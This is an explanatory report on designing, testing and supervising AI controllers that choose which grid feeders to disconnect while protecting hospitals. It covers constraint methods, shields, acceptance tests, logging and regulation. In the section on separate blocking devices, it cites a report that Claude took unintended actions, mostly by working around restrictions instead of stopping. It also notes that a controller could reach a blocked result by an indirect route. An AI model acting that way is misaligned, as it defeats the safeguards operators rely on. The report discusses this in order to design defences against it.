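*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of limit. One limits the probability of any violation during an event. Others require the policy to stay within the limit at every step with probability 1, which is much closer to what most people mean by protecting a hospital.

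A limit on expected cost can be strict enough to also limit the probability of a violation. Suppose the cost is the number of time steps for which the hospital is disconnected, and its expected value is at most 0.01 per event. The chance of any disconnection is then at most 1%, because each event with a disconnection adds at least one step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version of this argument and also shows that the two limits are not equivalent. A policy that disconnects the hospital for ten steps in one event out of 200 has a violation probability of 0.5%, but it averages 0.05 steps per event, which exceeds the limit on expected cost.

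Setting the expected number of steps to zero would rule out disconnection, which would bring back the hard constraint and the problem at 19 MW.

**Barrier functions** suit quantities that change gradually, such as stored energy. Suppose a battery supporting the hospital holds 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) and must never fall below 2 MWh, so the margin is 8 MWh. A barrier rule might allow the margin to shrink by at most a quarter in each interval. The controller can then use 2 MWh in the first interval, 1.5 MWh in the next and about 1.1 MWh after that. Because the controller must discharge the battery more slowly as the margin shrinks, the stored energy never falls below the limit.

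If the hospital needs 2 MWh in every interval, the controller cannot follow the rule in the second interval unless the power comes from somewhere else. With barrier functions, it is still hard to guarantee that the controller will always have a permitted action, according to *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers* (2025). Barrier functions also suit breakers less well, because a breaker does not open gradually.

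**Blocking forbidden actions.** The simplest way to protect a hospital is to remove the command that opens its breaker from the controller's options. The controller then cannot choose that command, however much reward it would earn. This is easy to test, but the designer also has to block indirect routes to the same result. Opening a breaker upstream at the substation would also cut off the hospital. If the hospital has two supplies, two commands that are each harmless alone might together cut off both.

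One design lets the policy propose any command and has a separate program check each one before the equipment receives it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) called such a program a shield. The method has since grown into a research field, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reviews it, including its advantages and drawbacks.

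Krasowski and colleagues distinguish two ways of correcting a rejected command. The checker can replace it with a prepared safe action or with the permitted action closest to the original. The second method needs a careful definition of "closest". If the policy proposes disconnecting the hospital for an 8 MW cut, the checker could spare it by disconnecting A and D instead, which changes three switches. Disconnecting A and C instead also changes three switches but would cut 11 MW, so a checker that only counts switches would rank the two options equally.

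Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, built a checker of this kind for a simulated transmission grid. It simulates each proposed action and rejects any that would overload a line or split the grid. After rejecting an action, it searches a small set of prepared alternatives for the one with the fewest changes. It has no rule about protected customers, so a utility that used the design would have to add one.

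A controller that checks only one step ahead can also make a choice that forces it to break a rule later. Suppose the shortage stays at 8 MW and every ordinary feeder must have power for three hours after being off for three. If the controller disconnects A and D first, then B and C, it can alternate between the two pairs and keep the hospital on indefinitely. If it starts with A and C, the choice passes a one-step check because the hospital still has power. But three hours later only B and D are available, and they total 7 MW, so the controller would have to disconnect the hospital or keep A or C off for longer than three hours.

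Krasowski and colleagues describe stronger guarantees that avoid this. They rely on a check that allows an action only if a safe action will remain available at every later step until the event ends. The check needs a forecast of the longest and deepest shortage the controller might face. If the shortage is worse than forecast, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Errors in the customer list and network model

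None of these methods can protect a hospital that is missing from the data. If engineers have moved the hospital onto feeder A but the map does not show it, both the hard constraint and the strict priority order will disconnect the hospital along with feeders A and D to cut 8 MW. A policy trained with that map has learned that disconnecting A carries no penalty. The command block applies to the wrong breaker, and a checker that uses the same map will approve the cut. These methods would also have failed to protect the gas plants missing from the lists in Texas.

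A mathematical guarantee about a model holds for the real grid only if the model allows for everything relevant that can happen there. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require the model to cover more possibilities than the real system, including uncertainty about its current state. In this example, a controller unsure which feeder supplies the hospital would have to protect both the old one and A, leaving 13 MW available to cut. It could still provide 8 MW by disconnecting C and D, but anything above 13 MW would be infeasible. Protecting extra feeders because of this uncertainty shrinks the rotation pool, as adding customers to the protected list does.

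Embedded generation can also make the load figures wrong, so that a cut reduces demand by less than planned. *Chance-constrained allocation of UFLS candidate feeders* proposes choosing feeders so that the risk of cutting too little stays below a level the user specifies. This usually means cutting more than the nominal requirement, so the designer must decide how many extra homes to disconnect for greater certainty.

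A checker is more useful if its information comes from a different source than the controller's. For example, a voltage signal from the hospital's own switchboard does not depend on the utility's map. If the signal disappears when feeder A opens, the controller can detect the problem and request permission to reconnect the feeder. This could shorten an outage from hours to minutes, though it would not prevent the original error.

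### Absolute limits or ranked limits

There are good reasons to make the hospital's protection absolute. A tester can fairly easily verify that a controller never opens a particular breaker. A ranked limit lets the controller open it under certain conditions, which a faulty sensor or an attacker's false order for 19 MW could trigger. People may also come to use an exception more often than its designers intended.

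Those arguments work best for limits that the controller can always obey by doing nothing, such as "Never reconnect a line while a crew is working on it", since the line can stay off for as long as necessary. They work less well for the hospital's supply, because the hospital can also lose power when the controller does nothing. An absolute rule against opening the hospital's breaker only restricts the controller's commands, but people could easily mistake it for a guarantee that the hospital will have power.

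The better design is probably a ranked limit with a named fallback, meaning steps that the utility writes down in advance, with a named person responsible for the last one. For a 19 MW cut the steps could be:

1. Disconnect A to D, which provides 18 MW.
2. Ask the hospital and its neighbours to reduce their load by 1 MW.
3. Confirm the remaining shortage with a second measurement and ask the system operator whether another area can cover it.
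4. Ask the duty engineer to decide whether to disconnect the hospital's feeder and restore B and D.

The controller also needs an instruction for when the engineer does not answer. One reasonable default would be to disconnect the hospital only if its generator is already running and has enough fuel, and otherwise to keep its feeder on and alert the system operator. Keeping the feeder on poses a small risk to the wider grid, so the system operator would have to agree to this default beforehand. It also works only for shortages that develop over minutes, because in a sudden failure the under-frequency relays will act first.

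In this design, the controller can disconnect ordinary feeders by itself. As long as a person can respond in time, it can never disconnect the hospital without that person's approval. If no one can respond in time, it follows the default that people approved earlier.

Publishing every exception would make it harder for exceptions to become routine. Western Australia's market rules provide a model. According to AEMO's *WEM Relaxed Constraints* (2025), the dispatch software relaxed limits 9,127 times between April and June 2025, counting each limit once for every five-minute interval in which it was relaxed. Of these relaxations, 8,817 were of limits on how fast power stations could increase output, and 201 were of network limits. The software relaxed no limits in 70% of intervals.

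A single total would hide one disconnected hospital among thousands of minor adjustments. A load-shedding log should therefore list each protected site separately, with the size of the shortage, the alternatives the controller rejected and the name of the person who approved the cut.

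## Testing and supervising AI controllers that can disconnect customers

Grid operators in 2026 use learned systems mainly to forecast and to advise control room staff. The British and Texan operators' published plans describe no learned system that can disconnect customers without a person's approval. Relays and scheduling software already do this, but they follow settings that an engineer can read and check. Engineers can't read a learned controller's rules in this way, so a utility has to test how the controller behaves and limit the damage it could do if the tests miss something.

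### What AI does in control rooms

ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning forecasting tools in use in Texas. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries will hold, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible customers. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and also a day and a week ahead. ERCOT was also developing a tool to find errors in market data. Its existing checks could miss some of these errors for more than six months.

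ERCOT lists load shedding only as a possible future use of AI. It suggests that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could interpret the state of the grid in an emergency and advise operators on power cuts. It also warns that these models lack safety guardrails and are poorly adapted to physical principles. Much of ERCOT's data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access, which would be a serious problem for a controller that relied on a list of hospitals.

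Britain is at a similar stage. According to NESO's *Digitalisation Strategy and Action Plan* (2026), the Volta programme is bringing AI into the control room to help with real-time decisions and scheduling. NESO's *The Volta programme* lists Tapestry, a project at Alphabet's innovation lab, as one of the partners. Tapestry is working on dispatch, the instructions to power stations on how much to produce. In the United States, *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a national laboratory's tool that runs on local computers and interprets alarms.

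Lucy Yu, the UK government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, concluded in the *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026) that letting software run parts of the grid within set limits was "neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world today". However, AI already helps to manage electric vehicle charging, according to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026). This can delay a customer's power, but charging a car an hour late is a much smaller problem than leaving a house with no supply.

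### Experiments on simulated grids

Research on AI controllers is ahead of their use in practice. PNNL, a US national laboratory, lists an earlier project, HADREC, that applied deep reinforcement learning to real-time emergency grid control. More recent experiments include explicit safety limits, but these limits protect the network and do not give a hospital priority over a warehouse.

*PowerZooJax* (2026) is a set of simulated power systems for training and comparing controllers. In one task, the controller can reduce six flexible loads or shift them to a later time. Every half hour, it receives a reward that is higher when less power is lost in the wires, and a penalty for each point on the network where the voltage is outside the safe band. One baseline is a simple rule under which each load responds only to its own voltage.

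*PowerZooJax* limits expected voltage violations but does not rule them out. The controller receives data on how far each load has been reduced and how much energy that load is owed later, but not on who depends on it. Rewarding lower losses could also lead the controller to cut remote customers first.

*RL2Grid* (2025) covers a different task, in which the controller reconfigures substations to keep the grid within its limits, changing at most one per step. The benchmark counts unmet demand, or a split in the grid, as a violation. Its indicator for unmet demand is 1 whenever generation is less than demand and 0 otherwise. One step with 500 MW missing therefore counts as one violation and two steps with 1 MW missing count as two, so training on that indicator alone would favour the 500 MW shortfall. Because any shedding counts as a failure, the controller is not trained to choose which customers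 to disconnect.

Testers may learn most from an experiment that disconnects no customers. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) studies a controller that sets the output of ten generators using noisy readings of demand at 36 substations. The experiment replays the same demand and weather three times with different load information: an uncorrected forecast, a statistically corrected estimate and the true values. Any difference in the result must therefore come from the load information. Under a fixed hand-written rule, the simulated grid survived substantially longer with the corrected estimate than with the uncorrected forecast. The experiment also tests a trained controller on larger errors than it met in training.

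Severe shortages are rare, so a good average score is weak evidence that a load-shedding controller will handle them well. Researchers could add a few protected feeders to the benchmarks used to test these controllers and report separately each time the controller disconnects one.

A utility may also have little reason to use a learned system to choose the feeders. Rotating cuts usually come with hours of warning, which is enough time for ordinary optimisation software, and sudden failures need relays. Machine learning is probably more useful for forecasting the load and embedded generation on each feeder, with a conventional program then using those forecasts to choose which feeders to open. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises infrastructure owners to consider whether an established technology would meet their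 needs before they adopt AI.

### An acceptance test in six parts

A utility that still wants an AI controller should make it pass a fixed set of tests before connecting it to real breakers. The tests below use the five feeders from the previous section. The hospital's feeder carries 8 MW, and feeders A, B, C and D carry 5, 4, 6 and 3 MW. The time limits are suggestions, and each utility should set limits for its own network before testing begins.

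| Test | Pass condition | Who may override |
|---|---|---|
| Protected site missing from the list | The software finds the site in an outside register and keeps its feeder on until someone resolves the mismatch | Duty engineer, after contacting the site |
| Rerouted feeder | The hospital stays on, or gets its power back within a minute if no record showed the change | Duty engineer |
| Exhausted rotation pool | The controller gives warning as soon as rotation becomes impossible, then follows the written fallback | Control room manager, for any use of relay feeders |
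| False sensor reading | No protected feeder opens because of a single reading, and the cut still reaches the required size | Duty engineer, after checking another instrument |
| Lost communications | Breakers hold their positions, relays keep working and staff take over the rota within 15 minutes | Duty engineer, by telephone or on site |
| Protected site that must be cut | Its feeder opens only with recorded approval or under the default agreed beforehand | Duty engineer, who may also refuse |

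In the missing-site test, the tester deletes a dialysis centre from the protected list and orders an 8 MW cut. The centre should be on feeder A or D, which the controller would normally disconnect, because a faulty controller would pass by luck if the centre were on C. The software can pass by comparing its list with the health regulator's register. If the centre is in no register, nothing can spare it from the first cut, so the tester should check that staff can restore its supply within ten minutes of a phone call and that the next rotation leaves it on.

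In the rerouted-feeder test, the tester moves the hospital onto feeder A without updating the map. If the live switch positions show the change, the controller should cut C and D instead, for a total of 9 MW. In a second run, the crew has moved a switch by hand without reporting it. The hospital then loses power when the controller cuts A, and the controller has to detect this from the voltage signal at the hospital's switchboard. It should ask for permission to open C before closing A, so that the total cut never falls below 8 MW.

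The tester should check what the controller does when it has no feeders left to rotate. If the order is to cut 8 MW, the controller can alternate between disconnecting feeders A and D and disconnecting B and C. The tester then raises the order to 16 MW, which requires disconnecting all four ordinary feeders at once. The controller should report that it can't rotate them as soon as the order arrives, not three hours later when customers expect their power back. Austin Energy received new orders as often as every 30 minutes in 2021, so the tester should keep changing the order at that pace.

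**False reading.** Suppose the meter on feeder A is stuck at 5 MW when the real load is 2 MW. Opening A and D then saves only 5 MW. The controller should detect the shortfall from the substation's own meter and open B as well, for a total of 9 MW. In another run, the tester sends a false order for 19 MW while other measurements still show a shortage of 8 MW. The hospital must stay on. The tester then replays each run with correct readings, as in the load-uncertainty experiment, to see whether the false reading changed the result.

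To test lost communications, the tester cuts the link after feeders A and D have opened. Both should stay open until staff reconnect them, because reconnecting them automatically during the shortage would be dangerous. Staff should continue the rotation from a printed schedule so that customers on A and D are not left without power indefinitely. Every command also needs an expiry time. Otherwise, an old instruction to open B and C could arrive when the link returns and leave all four feeders off. The controller should read the actual position of every breaker before it sends new commands.

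The ordinary feeders cannot supply a 19 MW cut on their own, so meeting it in full means disconnecting the hospital. The tester runs the fallback steps three times, with an engineer who approves, one who refuses and one who does not answer. If the engineer approves, the controller should disconnect the hospital's feeder and restore B and D. If the engineer refuses, it should keep the hospital on and tell the system operator that the cut is 1 MW short. Testers should also record how long the engineer takes to answer, because the default for silence needs a realistic time limit.

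### How many tests are enough

Passing each test once proves little about a learned controller, which may behave differently when the weather or the load changes slightly. If it gets through 300 varied simulated shortages without wrongly disconnecting a protected site, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% per shortage. A standard approximation for this upper limit, at 95% confidence, is 3 divided by the number of failure-free trials. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 simulated shortages without a failure. That is feasible on a computer, but the result applies only to shortages like the simulated ones.

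CISA recommends testing in stages, first on purpose-built test infrastructure, then on realistic systems with real hardware, before any trial in live operation. The UK government suggests shadow operation, in which the software makes proposals while people continue to run the system, followed by a gradual transfer of responsibility. In shadow operation, a load-shedding controller could draw up a rota every day for staff to compare with their own. This would reveal errors in the lists and data links, but much less about how the controller would behave in a severe shortage, so the utility would also need to replay past emergencies such as the one in Texas.

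Retraining creates a new controller, even if the supplier calls it an update, so the utility should repeat the whole test. It should also repeat the missing-site and rerouted-feeder tests after major changes to the network.

### Logs and overrides

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. After a wrongful disconnection, such a utility could not tell whether the list, the map, a sensor or the model caused it. CISA advises owners to record the system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to give the AI its own identity in the logs so that nobody confuses its actions with those of a person or another machine.

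For each load-shedding decision, the log should contain:

- the order received, with its source and time
- the versions of the model, protected list and network map in use
- the sensor readings the controller used, including any it rejected
- the feeders it chose and the alternatives it considered
- each command sent, and the breaker position measured afterwards
- every refused command
- every approval, refusal or override, with the person's name and reason.

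The controller should be able to add to this log but not change or delete entries. To check the log, the utility can give the entries from one test to an engineer who was not there and ask why feeder A opened. If the engineer cannot work it out within a day, the utility should consider the log inadequate, even if the controller chose the right feeders.

Any operator on duty should be able to stop the controller without asking permission, provided that a manual schedule is ready, because the shortage continues after the software stops. Overriding the controller's safeguards should be harder than stopping it. The duty engineer can authorise a single cut to a protected site, but removing the site from the list should take two people, one of them outside the control room. The software's supplier should have no power to do either during an emergency.

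### A separate device that refuses commands

A utility can build its protection rule into the AI controller through training and penalties, or put a separate device between the controller and the breakers. The device would check each command and block any that would open a hospital's breaker without the duty engineer's authorisation. That authorisation should arrive by a route the controller cannot use, such as a key switch or a separate terminal.

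| | Rule inside the model | Separate device |
|---|---|---|
| After retraining | May change without anyone noticing | Stays the same |
| Testing | Needs many simulated shortages | Can cover every combination of a few simple inputs |
| Finding another way to make the cut | Can choose other feeders itself | Can only refuse, so the controller needs an alternative |
| Main weakness | Unfamiliar conditions | Routes to the hospital that its rules do not cover |

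The separate device is much stronger evidence that the hospital is safe from the controller, but the controller could still cut the hospital off indirectly, for example by opening an upstream breaker. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, in most cases working around a restriction instead of stopping. The device should therefore sit on every path the controller can use to operate equipment, and the controller should have no password or network access that would let it change the device's rules. Repeated attempts to send a refused command should set off an alarm.

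A device that blocks wrongful disconnections needs independent data as much as independent hardware. Suppose the controller wrongly tries to cut off a hospital in one shortage in 100, and the device fails to stop it once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are unrelated, the hospital wrongly loses power in one shortage in 100,000. But suppose both use the same map, which shows the hospital on the wrong feeder in one shortage in 200, and the controller opens the hospital's real feeder in half of those cases. The hospital then loses power in at least one shortage in 400, however reliable the device is. A voltage signal from the hospital would reduce that risk more than a second copy of the software.

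A device that stops the controller from disconnecting protected customers must block only the controller's commands. Protective relays still have to open a hospital's breaker during a short circuit, or the fault could start a fire or injure someone. Under-frequency relays and manual switches should also bypass the device. If the device fails, it should block the controller's commands to open protected breakers but still let the controller disconnect ordinary feeders to reduce demand.

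### Human approval and its limits

The best argument for human approval is that an engineer can find out things the software has no data on. By phoning the sites, the engineer may learn that a hospital's generator is under repair, or that a water works can safely stop for an hour. An engineer can also recognise an order that makes no sense. Requiring approval adds little burden in a planned shortage, because decisions to cut protected sites are rare and there is usually time to make them.

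Oversight weakens when people have to approve too many decisions. The UK government describes an operator who is formally responsible for the network but cannot meaningfully scrutinise software that processes thousands of variables a second. The number of instructions that NESO's control room issued to balance the grid rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to more than 200,000, too many for anyone to consider each one carefully. An engineer who has to approve hundreds of ordinary feeders in one shift may approve a hospital's feeder just as quickly.

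The engineer should therefore approve the whole rota before it starts and give separate approval only for exceptions, such as opening a protected feeder or one reserved for the relays. Each request should show the size of the shortage, the site's remaining fuel and the alternatives. Utilities can test whether approval works by including bad proposals in exercises. If engineers catch 15 out of 20, approval stops about three quarters of such errors, and the other safeguards must catch the rest.

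CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and recommends training them to check the AI's output against other sensors. A control room could run one exercise a year with the controller switched off, which would also test the printed schedule.

How long an engineer can take to decide depends on how fast frequency is falling. In Texas in 2021, it fell by about 0.3 Hz in five minutes. At that rate, an engineer who took 90 seconds would have let it fall by another 0.09 Hz, which may be tolerable. In the worked example for a sudden failure, it fell by 0.2 Hz every second, so even the last stage of British relays would have operated more than a minute before the same engineer decided. Relays have to handle failures that fast, and an AI controller should not be able to delay the relays or change their settings during an emergency.

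### Current guidance and law

The most specific guidance is a set of voluntary principles that CISA published on 3 December 2025 with the FBI, the US National Security Agency and cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The principles cover operational technology, meaning computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

The agencies advise owners to limit how far AI actively controls infrastructure without a human in the loop, and to have conventional automation or manual control as a fallback, with thresholds for when to switch. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. Choosing whether to cut off a hospital is surely a safety decision, so under this guidance a language model could summarise the options but should not make the choice.

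The mandatory American rules are less specific. NERC's cybersecurity standards do not mention AI because nearly all of them predate its widespread use, according to a practitioner's post on Energy Central. A utility still has to meet those standards when it connects AI to a control system. ERCOT notes that the definitions in the standards may need revising before operators can run some grid systems in the cloud, so the current definitions could rule out a controller that depends on a remotely hosted model. NERC-certified operators are responsible for real-time decisions in North American control rooms. EOP-011-4 sets the same requirements for load-shedding plans whether a person or a program selects the feeders.

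Britain has not settled its rules. The UK government was collecting evidence until 6 November 2026 on how to introduce autonomy safely in stages and keep people accountable, and planned to respond in a strategy before the end of the year. Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks* recommends clear governance for increasing autonomy.

The EU AI Act will impose firmer duties on suppliers of high-risk AI, which includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating, or in critical digital infrastructure. These suppliers will have to manage risks, build in automatic logging and make sure people can override or stop the system. A controller that can disconnect a hospital probably counts as high-risk, while a tool that only forecasts demand may not. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's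 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A conventional load-shedding program could therefore fall outside it, even though an error in its list of protected customers would cut off the same hospital as an error in an AI controller's list. Utilities should put AI and conventional controllers through the same acceptance test.
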